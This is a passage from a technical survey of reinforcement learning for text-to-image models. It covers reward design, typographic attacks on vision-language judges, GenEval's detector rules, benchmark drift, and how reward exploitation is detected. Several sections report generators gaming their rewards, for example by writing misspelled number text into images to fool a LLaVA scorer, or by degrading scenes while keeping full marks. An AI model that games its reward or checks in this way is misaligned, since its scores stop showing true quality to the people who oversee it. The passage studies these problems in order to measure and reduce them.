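### Alignment against diversity

Hu, Zhang and colleagues try to reduce this loss of variety, which they attribute to DDPO giving every denoising step equal credit. Equal credit reinforces the early steps that set a cartoon style along with the later steps that produced the right objects.

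Their method, B²-DiffuRL, makes two changes. It begins by training only the last 14 of the 20 denoising steps and gradually includes the earlier ones. Like TreeGRPO, it also branches, generating three pictures from the same half-finished image so that they share most of their layout and style. It then trains on the best and worst of the three. The branches still differ enough to learn from. When the pictures separated with 14 steps to go, 43% of the sets contained both a well-aligned and a poorly aligned picture, compared with 8% when they separated with two steps to go.

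The researchers trained on three kinds of prompt, using the plain CLIP cosine as the reward. To measure variety, they used a version of the inception score,

$$\text{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big),$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is a network's distribution over labels for one picture and $p(y)$ is the average over all pictures. If every picture leads to the same distribution, the score is 1, and it rises as the pictures differ more clearly. The alignment figures below come from prompts that the models had not seen in training.

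| Prompts | Alignment: base | DDPO | B²-DiffuRL | Variety: base | DDPO | B²-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and activities | 0.352 | 0.370 | 0.375 | 1.318 | 1.289 | 1.313 |
| Coloured fruit and vegetables | 0.317 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 1.413 | 1.332 | 1.358 |
| Positions of two objects | 0.298 | 0.313 | 0.318 | 1.358 | 1.327 | 1.335 |

DDPO and B²-DiffuRL both raised alignment and reduced variety for every kind of prompt. Hu, Zhang and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off, but B²-DiffuRL did better on both measures throughout their results, which suggests that DDPO lost more variety than necessary. For the fruit and vegetable prompts, DDPO lost the most variety and gained almost no alignment on new prompts.

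On the animal prompts, B²-DiffuRL avoided about 80% of the loss in variety that DDPO caused, but on the other two prompt sets it avoided only about a third and a quarter. The inception score is a rough measure and may understate the loss of variety in style, because pictures of 45 different animals differ clearly from one another even if they are all cartoons.

The study also showed eighty people, from undergraduates to PhD level, three pictures for the same prompt (one each from the base model, the DDPO model and the B²-DiffuRL model) and asked them to pick the one that fitted the prompt best. They chose the B²-DiffuRL picture most often for all three kinds of prompt. For this model, the gain in CLIPScore therefore came with a real improvement in prompt alignment. The raters compared only finished models, so their votes don't show whether longer training would have raised the score further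 while making the alignment worse.

### "Sixx ttutttas"

The LLaVA reward failed when Black and colleagues used it to teach counting. They trained a model with DDPO on prompts of the form "$n$ animals", such as "six turtles". The model learned to label its pictures with text loosely resembling the number, instead of drawing the right number of animals, and LLaVA described the pictures as if the text gave the count. One published example shows eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas".

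This explanation of how the behavior developed is partly guesswork. Image generators sometimes add stray lettering to a picture. If a few samples contained marks that looked like "six", and LLaVA described them as pictures of six turtles, BERTScore would find close matches for both words of the prompt. Those samples would receive higher rewards than pictures with the wrong number of turtles and no lettering. DDPO would make similar lettering more likely, and in the next round the clearest lettering would score highest. Misspelled lettering could also raise the reward if it was close enough to influence LLaVA's description.

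Black and colleagues identify this as a typographic attack, a known weakness in which written words override what a picture otherwise shows. The weakness probably comes from CLIP's training. Web pictures that contain words, such as posters and product photographs, often have captions that repeat those words, so reading them helps CLIP match pictures with captions. As a result, the word "six" in a picture moves the picture's embedding towards that of the text "six". CLIP embeddings also often lose exact counts, so a scorer built on them, such as LLaVA, is much more sensitive to the written number than to the actual number of objects.

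Ignoring all lettering would be a poor remedy because some prompts ask for text. Cho and colleagues' benchmark includes 100 such prompts, including one for a painting of a landscape with a handwritten note. A scorer has to read the note to grade that picture, but for "six turtles" it has to treat lettering as irrelevant to the count.

### Newer judges and written words

Recent vision-language models are harder to mislead, but none in the largest test to date was immune. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They collected 1,162 photographs and made a copy of each with the word covered. Each model was then asked what the picture showed and had to choose between the object and the written word.

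| Model | Correct, word covered | Correct, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

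The CLIP encoder on its own chose the written word about two times out of three. LLaVA did better with the same encoder, especially when it had a larger language model, so the language model can correct some of the encoder's mistakes. Size isn't the only factor, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored only 71%. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one didn't clearly help and lowered the model's general performance.

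These results probably understate the risk of reward exploitation, because Westerhoff and colleagues used fixed photographs that nobody had optimised against a particular model. A reinforcement learning run generates tens of thousands of pictures and favours the highest-scoring ones, so even an error that affects 3% of pictures may be common enough for training to reinforce. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that larger notes misled the encoders more, and a generator can learn to produce larger text.

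The task also differs from counting, which the models do less reliably than naming objects. A clock is plainly not a taxi, but a picture of eight turtles with the words "six turtles" above it is wrong only about the number. However, all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

Changing the wording of the question might help. The open request for a description given to LLaVA encourages it to mention the lettering. VQAScore checks whether the image shows "six turtles", and a picture containing those words does, in a sense, show that. "How many turtles are there?" directs the model to the animals. DEPICT's prompt limits the model to the visual evidence in the image, but lettering inside the picture is visual evidence too. Without a training run that compares these wordings, it is unclear whether any of them would have prevented the exploit. Another option is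 to count with an object detector, as the GenEval benchmark does.

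## Prompt-image alignment scored by object detectors and text readers

An object detector lists the objects it detects in an image, with a name, a bounding box and a confidence score for each. A fixed rule can then check the list against the prompt. If the prompt specifies six turtles and the list contains eight, the image fails, regardless of any words written in it. For lettering, a text-recognition network can transcribe the text in the image, and a rule can compare the transcription with the string specified in the prompt.

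Researchers often call such rewards verifiable because the rule has a definite right answer. The term slightly overstates their reliability, since the rule is applied to the output of a trained network, which can miss an object or misread a letter.

### How GenEval marks a picture

The best-known rules come from *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark of 553 short prompts. A script fills in templates to make six kinds of prompt: one object, two different objects, two to four copies of one object, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects in two different colours. The object names are the 80 classes of MS COCO, a collection of labelled photographs that the detector, Mask2Former, was also trained on.

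The program first discards detections with a confidence below 0.3. For counting prompts, it raises this threshold to 0.9 because the detector tends to produce extra boxes when an image contains several objects of the same type. The number of remaining boxes must then equal the number in the prompt.

For positions, the program compares the centres of the boxes. Object B counts as being to the right of object A only if

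$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A+w_B),$$

where $x$ is the horizontal centre and $w$ the width. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a bench left of a bear", the bench is 160 pixels wide and the bear 140. The bear's centre must then lie more than 30 pixels to the right of the bench's. Without this margin, two objects drawn almost on top of each other could pass.

To check an object's colour, the program crops the image to the object's bounding box, fills the background with grey and uses CLIP to choose among ten colours. CLIP often matches colours to the wrong objects in a whole scene, but here it classifies one object at a time.

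A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. The overall score is the average of the pass rates for the six kinds of prompt. Extra objects cause a picture to fail only on counting prompts, so a picture of three books and two laptops passes for "a photo of a book and a laptop".

Ghosh and colleagues list some typical sources of error: the colour check can fail when the background shows through holes in an object, overlapping objects can merge into one box, and the detector is less accurate on clip art than on photographs. Class names also cause errors. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy every time. The detector labelled the toy a teddy bear, a separate class from "bear", so every picture failed. When they checked for a teddy bear instead, every picture passed.

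### The counting and text rewards

A model that nearly always fails learns little from a pass-or-fail score. For Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. If a prompt asks for $N_{\text{ref}}$ objects and the detector finds $N_{\text{gen}}$, the reward is

$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}.$$

If a prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with three or five scores $1-1/4=0.75$. An error of one lowers the score more when the requested number is small, so if the prompt asks for two giraffes, an image with one scores 0.5.

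For colour and position prompts, a picture earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position. According to Zhang and Liu, the credit for position is all-or-nothing in the released code. If none of the 24 pictures in a group has the requested arrangement, the model can still learn from the group to draw both objects, but not how to arrange them. If the model gets a prompt right once in 20 tries, about 29% of its groups ($0.95^{24}$) will contain no correct picture. The reward is stricter than the benchmark in that a picture loses credit for extra objects on every kind of prompt.

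The text reward uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. If $N_e$ is the edit distance between the text in the picture and the requested text, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the length of the requested text, then

$$r=\max\!\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right).$$

A sign that should read "OPEN" but reads "OPFN" scores $1-1/4=0.75$. Liu and colleagues also report the average of this reward as "text accuracy". A twelve-letter sign with one wrong letter scores 0.92, so an average of 0.92 doesn't mean 92% of the signs are correct.

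The code is more lenient than the formula. A copy in a later project, *Pref-Restoration / DiffusionNFT / flow_grpo / ocr.py*, ignores capitalisation and spaces and gives a reward of 1 if the requested string occurs anywhere in the recognised text, so "REOPENING" scores 1 for "OPEN". Other lettering lowers the reward only when the requested word is misspelled. If the picture shows "OPFN" and, below it, "DAILY", the extra letters count as errors and the reward is 0, but correcting the first word to "OPEN" raises the reward to 1. This probably favours pictures with little other text while the model is still learning to spell.

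### What the rules leave free

Each rule looks at a small part of the picture, and training can change the rest without losing reward.

| Request | Enough for full marks | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| Four giraffes | Four confident giraffe detections | Anatomy, texture, background, realism |
| A red umbrella and a green cow | One of each, with the right colours according to CLIP | Shade, lighting, surroundings |
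| A laptop below a sports ball | One of each, with centres far enough apart | Relative size, whether the scene makes physical sense |
| A jewellery shop window with the words "diamond sale" | The requested letters, in order | The shop, the jewellery, the size and style of the lettering |

The checks are coarse even for the objects they detect. Ghosh and colleagues point out that GenEval can verify the number of people in a picture but not the number of fingers on their hands. Text recognition has a similar limit, since a badly formed "E" earns full credit if the reader still recognises it. *TextAlign* (2026) notes that standard text readers return only a string and don't assess whether the letters are deformed, and *TextPecker* (2026) criticises earlier text rewards for overlooking flaws such as missing or spurious strokes.

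The reward in the last row of the table leaves out the most of the prompt. If a prompt describes a shop window in two sentences and puts two words in quotation marks, the reward depends only on those two words.

### The gains

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on each reward, with a KL penalty. Its GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, and its text accuracy from 59% to 92%. In another run, they trained on 60 object classes and tested on 20 others. The table gives the GenEval results for both.

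| Kind of prompt | Base model | Trained | Base model, unseen objects | Trained, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colour | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Two coloured objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

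Position improved most, and it also had the largest share of the training prompts, 7 in every 17.

Other researchers have reproduced these results. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, reran Flow-GRPO on the same base model and reached 0.97 on GenEval and 0.966 on text rendering. Zhang and Liu tested the released GenEval model on fresh samples and measured a rise from 0.64 to 0.94. When they also required the exact number of every object, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.91.

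### Evidence that some of the skill is real

The model's position score for objects it wasn't trained on rose from 0.26 to 0.84, so it had learned more than how to draw particular pairs of things. In another test, Liu and colleagues trained the model to draw two, three or four objects and then asked for five or six. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, but the model still failed more than half the time, so it hadn't learned to count in general.

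Both tests keep GenEval's rules. A more independent check is T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark whose objects and relationships differ substantially from those in the training prompts. The same model that scored 0.95 on GenEval had these results:

| Category | Base model | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in the picture plane | 0.285 | 0.545 |
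| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The score for position in the picture plane, which the reward checks directly, nearly doubled. Depth and shape scores also improved, although no rule covers them. The texture score fell by only about 0.01, too little to support a conclusion on its own, but texture is among the properties the reward does not constrain.

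Zhang and Liu asked whether training teaches the model to do anything new or only makes it succeed more often at things it could already do sometimes. They generated 32 pictures for each GenEval prompt with the base model and 32 with the trained model, starting from the same random seeds. For single objects, two objects, counting and colours, the base model solved almost every prompt at least once in 32 tries. It needed between 4 and 10 attempts to succeed as often as the trained model did in one.

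On position, by contrast, the base model never succeeded on 31 of the 100 prompts in 32 tries, while the trained model solved those same prompts 93% of the time. Even when the base model drew both objects for one of these prompts, it arranged them as asked in 5% of cases, compared with 98% for the trained model.

Zhang and Liu attribute this, like the dolphin on a bike, to all the prompts sharing one network. Successes on some position prompts help with the rest because the failures have the same cause: the model ignores words such as "left". In their own training runs with 20 held-out object classes, new position prompts became solvable first for objects used in training and later for the held-out ones.

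For all the skills other than position, generating eight pictures with the base model and using the same detector to pick the best recovers 90% of the gain. A developer who can do eight times as much sampling could therefore leave the weights unchanged, which would preserve the background, texture and style that the rules don't protect. For position, the same selection recovers only 41%.

The gain in position is probably a real improvement in following prompts, because exploiting a quirk of the detector is unlikely, on its own, to put the cup on the correct side of the umbrella. But all of these success rates depend on the detector, so the model may have partly learned to suit it.

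### Full marks and lost detail

A model can learn a real skill and still produce worse pictures. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev, another open image generator, on the same two tasks and published pairs of pictures that both get the maximum score. In each pair, one picture has a detailed scene, while the other, from a model trained with Flow-GRPO, has lost most of it. For one text-rendering prompt, a map became a giant banner with no map features left. On GenEval prompts, the pictures looked more and more like flat drawings as training continued.

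Some of the damage came from the text reader's errors. In one case, a picture showed the requested words correctly but at a slant, and the reader misread them and scored the picture 0.50. Flow-GRPO had learned to produce large, upright lettering, which the reader scored 1.0. But the reader made no error when it gave the same score to two pictures with correctly spelled text, because the rule did not score the rest of the scene.

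Wang, Chen and colleagues also asked 21 people to compare pictures for 20 text prompts. Each set had one picture from the untrained model, one from each of two Flow-GRPO checkpoints, and one from a model trained with their method, group-level direct reward optimization (GDRO). GDRO learns from ranked groups of pictures generated in advance. The numbers below are each model's share of the votes, and "tie" means a tie among the three trained models.

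| Model | Text reward | Best text | Best match with prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5% | 33% | 34% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 4% | 17% | 18% |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Tie | – | 83% | 14% | 7% |

Between the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints, the reward rose from 0.87 to 0.95, yet human judges mostly saw no difference in the text and chose the later pictures less often for quality. This is reward exploitation in the strict sense. The comparison with the untrained model is less clear because people divided their votes between two similar Flow-GRPO models, which together received 26% for prompt match, about the same as the untrained model. With only 20 prompts, small differences mean little.

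The human evaluation in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) also found that training Stable Diffusion 3 on a text reward made the pictures match the requested text better but look less attractive. Liu and colleagues, however, report very little reward exploitation in their own runs with a KL penalty.

Wang, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected score that falls when picture quality does. The vision-language scorer UnifiedReward rates each picture from 1 to 5 for prompt alignment, coherence and style. If $\hat u$ is the average of the three ratings and $r$ the text reward, then

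$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r\,(\hat u-3)+0.2.$$

They subtract 3 because the average rating mostly lies between 3 and 4, and add 0.2 only to make the graphs easier to draw. For the later Flow-GRPO model, $r=0.954$ and the average rating is $\hat u=3.295$, so the corrected score is $0.954\times(3.295-3)+0.2\approx0.481$. For GenEval, they average only coherence and style.

| Model | Text reward | Corrected | GenEval reward | Corrected |
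|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1-dev | 0.584 | 0.449 | 0.618 | 0.465 |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.871 | 0.548 | 0.852 | 0.476 |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.954 | 0.481 | 0.893 | 0.464 |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 0.570 | 0.852 | 0.515 |

On both tasks, the later Flow-GRPO model has a higher reward than the earlier one but a lower corrected score. On GenEval, its corrected score is back to that of the untrained model. GDRO does best, although its corrected score also stops rising at times during training. (The published ratings give 0.565 for GDRO on text, not 0.570, which doesn't affect the order.)

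The score depends heavily on its design. Subtracting 3 magnifies percentage changes in the ratings. On text, $\hat u$ fell by only 4% between the untrained model and the later Flow-GRPO model, but $\hat u-3$ fell by 31%. Leaving alignment out of the GenEval average matters even more. Including it would remove the decline, because the later Flow-GRPO model would score 0.509, slightly above the earlier one and well above the untrained model's 0.438.

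Wang, Chen and colleagues have a good reason for leaving out the alignment rating. GenEval prompts name only objects and attributes, so a picture that has lost its background and texture still matches the prompt perfectly, and the rating kept rising as the pictures got worse. Text-rendering prompts usually describe a whole scene, and on those the rating fell from 3.26 for the untrained model to 3.12 for the later Flow-GRPO model. The correction still relies on another learned scorer with its own faults, and Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't measure the damage precisely, so the pictures and the votes are stronger evidence than the formula.

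### Training on a benchmark's own prompts

Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with GenEval's official scripts and removed the test prompts, including versions that named the same two objects in reverse order. Zhang and Liu confirmed that none of the 553 test prompts is among the 33,199 distinct training prompts.

The model had trained on prompts very similar to those in the test. With 80 objects and three possible numbers, the script can produce only 240 counting prompts. The test uses 80 of them, and Zhang and Liu report that the training set contains exactly 160, so the model trained on every counting prompt that the test didn't use. For example, it might train on "two giraffes" and "three giraffes" and then be tested on "four giraffes". Position prompts offer far more combinations, about 25,000, but training and test prompts share the same sentence pattern, 80 nouns and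 four directions.

A high GenEval score after such training is weak evidence that the model can handle longer or differently worded requests. A bigger problem is that the test uses the same detector and almost the same rules as the reward. If the model learns to draw a shape that the detector mistakes for a giraffe, the test will count it as a giraffe too. Like the reward, the test also ignores lost backgrounds and flattened textures. GenEval can show that the optimisation worked on new prompts of a familiar kind, but it is nearly useless for detecting exploitation of the GenEval reward.

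Comparisons between models also become less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that their trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.95 on GenEval, while GPT-4o scores 0.84. GPT-4o, a general-purpose system, probably had no comparable training on these templates, so the difference doesn't show that the smaller model follows ordinary prompts better. The comparison was more informative before training, when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.63.

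## Checking a trained model: other scorers, benchmarks and human judges

The training score rises both when a model improves and when it exploits its reward, so developers need another measurement to find out whether the quality the reward was meant to measure has fallen. The cheapest is a held-out scorer, an automatic scorer not used in training. Developers can run one on every checkpoint, whereas collecting human judgements that often would be very expensive.

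### Held-out scorers during training

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an image generator with about a billion parameters, in separate runs of about 3,000 steps, each with a different reward. One run used the preference model HPS, and another used the object detector Grounding DINO. A third used an alignment judge, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt. They checked each run with held-out scorers, tracking eight scores in all, including the three rewards.

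Each run mainly improved scores of the same kind as its reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score but lowered scores for showing the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or the alignment judge raised that scorer's own score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a learned measure of image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The HPS run deteriorated fastest, and its scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.

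The pictures changed in ways that fit these curves. HPS training produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and the other two rewards produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. Under every reward, the model also drew malformed objects and bodies, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Janus-Pro is autoregressive, meaning it generates a picture token by token instead of by removing noise, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about diffusion models. A scorer has the same weaknesses whatever produced the picture, but a different kind of generator may exploit different ones first.

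In *Flow-DPPO*, Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a flow-matching model, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, on the score from a single alignment benchmark and tracked PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity on unrelated prompts. All three rose at first and later declined, much as the gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models.

A held-out score can fall without the pictures getting worse, because the held-out scorer has its own faults. Hong and colleagues also tested their models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures for prompts that require some knowledge. For example, a model asked for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should draw mooncakes. The table shows two of the ratings, for the small Janus-Pro and for a 7-billion-parameter version.

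| Reward used in training | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| Alignment judge | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |

GPT-4o's ratings of the small model rose after every kind of training, even for realism, which the malformed objects should have lowered. For the larger model, HPS training lowered both ratings. A developer checking the small HPS-trained model would conclude that it had got worse if they used Grounding DINO, but that it had improved if they used GPT-4o. Adding more automatic scores can't settle such a disagreement unless someone knows which score to trust for the fault in question.

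### Which scorers notice a malformed object

The 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures that Hong and colleagues collected allow a direct test of scorers. A scorer passes a pair if it gives the clean picture the higher score. A tie counts as half a pass, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
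| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

With 202 pairs, 53% is well within the range expected by chance, so HPS showed no sign of detecting the artefacts. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA, another measure of image quality, both scored the flawed picture higher in about three pairs out of five, which is harder to attribute to chance. Their scores may reflect something that accompanied the flaws in these pictures, such as stronger colour, but training a model on either score would still do little to discourage the flaws.

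In the accuracy column, Grounding DINO scores only slightly higher than HPS, but the two behave differently. When Grounding DINO gave the pictures different scores, it favoured the clean one in 46 of 59 pairs, or 78%. UnifiedReward did so in the same share of pairs, 86 of 110. These two scorers usually give both pictures the same score and seldom prefer the one with the artefact. This matters in reinforcement learning because a wrong preference rewards the model for producing malformed objects, whereas a tie only fails to discourage them.

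Hong and colleagues also built a scorer to detect artefacts. It reached 80% on these pairs, which suggests that a scorer can detect the flaws and that the others hadn't learned to.

### Why two scorers can miss the same fault

HPSv2, PickScore, CLIPScore and the LAION predictor are all built on CLIP networks. If CLIP gives a normal hand and a six-fingered hand nearly the same embedding, any smooth score computed from that embedding will be nearly the same for both. Fine-tuning can make the encoder separate such images, but only if the difference between them affected the ratings or choices in the training data. Scorers trained on similar data can therefore share a fault even if their networks differ.

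A simple model shows why this matters. Let $q$ be the true quality of a picture, $s$ an error that two scorers share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ their separate errors:

$$r_1=q+s+e_1,\qquad r_2=q+s+e_2.$$

Suppose training on $r_1$ lowers quality by 0.2, raises the shared error by 0.5 and raises the first scorer's own error by 0.7. The training score then rises by 1.0 and the held-out score $r_2$ rises by 0.3, although the pictures are worse. A third scorer with the same shared error would also give the worse pictures higher scores.

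A fall in the held-out score is stronger evidence than a rise, because training on $r_1$ tends to raise the error it shares with the held-out scorer. The late declines Ping and colleagues recorded are therefore a real warning. But all three of their held-out scores come from CLIP or fine-tuned versions of it, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

Shared encoders can't explain all the results of the test on image pairs. DeQA, which uses a large multimodal model, did no better than HPS, while ImageReward, which builds on BLIP, did considerably better. Hong and colleagues showed that many scorers overlook artefacts but did not establish why.

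Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing a judge from a different family of models, or by asking about a particular side effect. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) does both. It reports one set of results separately under two judges, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B. It also has InternVL3.5-38B answer four yes/no questions about every test picture to detect visual styles that nobody requested. Similar questions could have measured the drift to cartoons that Black and colleagues saw, but they detect only the styles that researchers think to ask about.

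The same work estimates how much an alignment score varies by chance between random seeds. With one image per prompt, the noise is about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt halves it. Even with four images, the scores of two FLUX.2-klein checkpoints are both noisy, so a difference of less than about 3 points between them could easily be chance.

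### GenEval's drift from human judgement

A benchmark lets laboratories compare results, but it still needs a scorer, and that scorer can become outdated. GenEval checks pictures with an object detector trained on the MS COCO photographs. When it was released in 2023, it agreed with human judges on 83% of pictures from the generators of the time. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators released over three years. Three people judged each picture, and the majority decided whether it passed.

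| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval was accurate to within about 3 points for the two oldest generators, but its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points too low. People ranked Gemini first, while it came third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Papers often report GenEval gains of 2 or 3 points, which are small compared with the 17.7-point error.

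Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector has stayed the same while the generated pictures have changed. For example, dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. A newer generator may draw a good table differently, and the detector then misses it.

The drift affects reinforcement learning as well as rankings. People accepted 77.0% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, while GenEval accepted 69.6%. A model with such a gap could raise its GenEval score by about 7 points by changing how it draws objects that are already correct, so that the detector recognises them. This may explain some of the gain that Liu and colleagues got by training the related Medium model with Flow-GRPO, but it is far too small to explain the full rise from 63% to 95%.

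Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, also found many wrongly rejected pictures. Their system generates a picture, checks it with detectors and other tools, and edits or regenerates it if a check fails. GenEval rejected 227 of the system's pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of those (84%) met the prompt. The 190 included all 16 pictures rejected on prompts for two different objects and 32 of the 36 rejected on prompts about position.

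If GPT-5.5 was right every time, the system's GenEval score should have been about 98% instead of 90%. The audit covered only pictures from one system that GenEval had rejected, so it couldn't find pictures that GenEval wrongly accepted. It also relied on another automatic judge. The human study by Kamath and colleagues is better evidence, and it also found that GenEval's scores were too low.

The drift isn't inherent to object detectors. For *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) built a checker from recent detection, segmentation and depth models. On 600 pictures, it agreed with people about as well as the best vision-language judge, which had more than 25 times as many parameters. They set some of the checker's thresholds using 140 of those pictures, which may have slightly improved its agreement.

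### GenEval 2 as a test and as a reward

Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 to be harder and to age more slowly. Its 800 prompts contain between 3 and 10 "atoms", each an object, attribute, number or relation. "A blue sheep playing with three pigs" has five. Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per atom and records the probability $p_i$ of the correct answer. For a prompt with $N$ atoms, the score meant to reflect whether the whole picture is correct is the geometric mean,

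$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}.$$

One low probability reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, but on long prompts the reduction can still be too small. If nine atoms have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.1, the picture scores 0.79, although a person who required every atom to be correct would fail it. With two atoms at 0.99 and one at 0.1, the score would be 0.46.

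This probably explains much of why the benchmark gives higher scores than human annotators do. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6% on it, but annotators found only 31.0% of its pictures completely correct. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores 22.8%, compared with 14.3% from annotators. The method is better at ranking pictures. Given one correct and one incorrect picture, it scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

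Vision-language judges also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three successive Qwen models, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model agreed well with people on pictures from generators older than itself, but less well on pictures from newer ones. Asking about one atom of the prompt at a time reduced the decline. Reinforcement learning could cause a similar problem within a single training run, since it changes the pictures a generator produces.

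By June 2026, less than six months after GenEval 2 appeared, Ping and colleagues were using it as a training reward. They generated 20,000 new prompts from the official templates and tested on the 800 published ones. In runs that combined GenEval 2 with other rewards, GenEval 2 scores rose from 12.4 to 51.6 for their best Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model and from 25.4 to 57.7 for their best FLUX.2-klein-base-9B model.

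Both results exceed the 44.6 that Kamath and colleagues reported for Gemini, a commercial model. The two studies may have used slightly different settings, but both tested the untrained FLUX.1-dev and got similar scores (21.1 and 23.3), so the trained models probably do score higher than Gemini. That doesn't show that they follow ordinary requests better, because they were trained on the benchmark's templates. Gemini presumably wasn't, yet its score was still more than 13 points above people's assessment, and training on the score could widen that gap.

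A benchmark can remain a useful test for models that did not train on it, but the models being compared also need to receive the same prompts. When Kamath and colleagues used longer, more detailed versions of the GenEval prompts, the human score for FLUX.1-dev rose from 73.1% to 95.3% without any change to its weights. A trained model given detailed prompts may therefore look much better than a base model given short ones, even if training contributed little.

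### What human ratings cost and how much people agree

The GenEval study required 23,226 annotations to assess 14 sets of 553 pictures, one set for each combination of generator and prompt wording. Assessing 20 checkpoints from a single training run in the same way would take another 33,180. Because of this workload, researchers usually ask people to judge only a few finished models, and little is known about when quality begins to fall during training.

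On GenEval's short prompts, all three annotators agreed about 85% of the time. Agreement was lower in the study by Elfatairy and colleagues, whose prompts include negations such as "a non-wooden bench". They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

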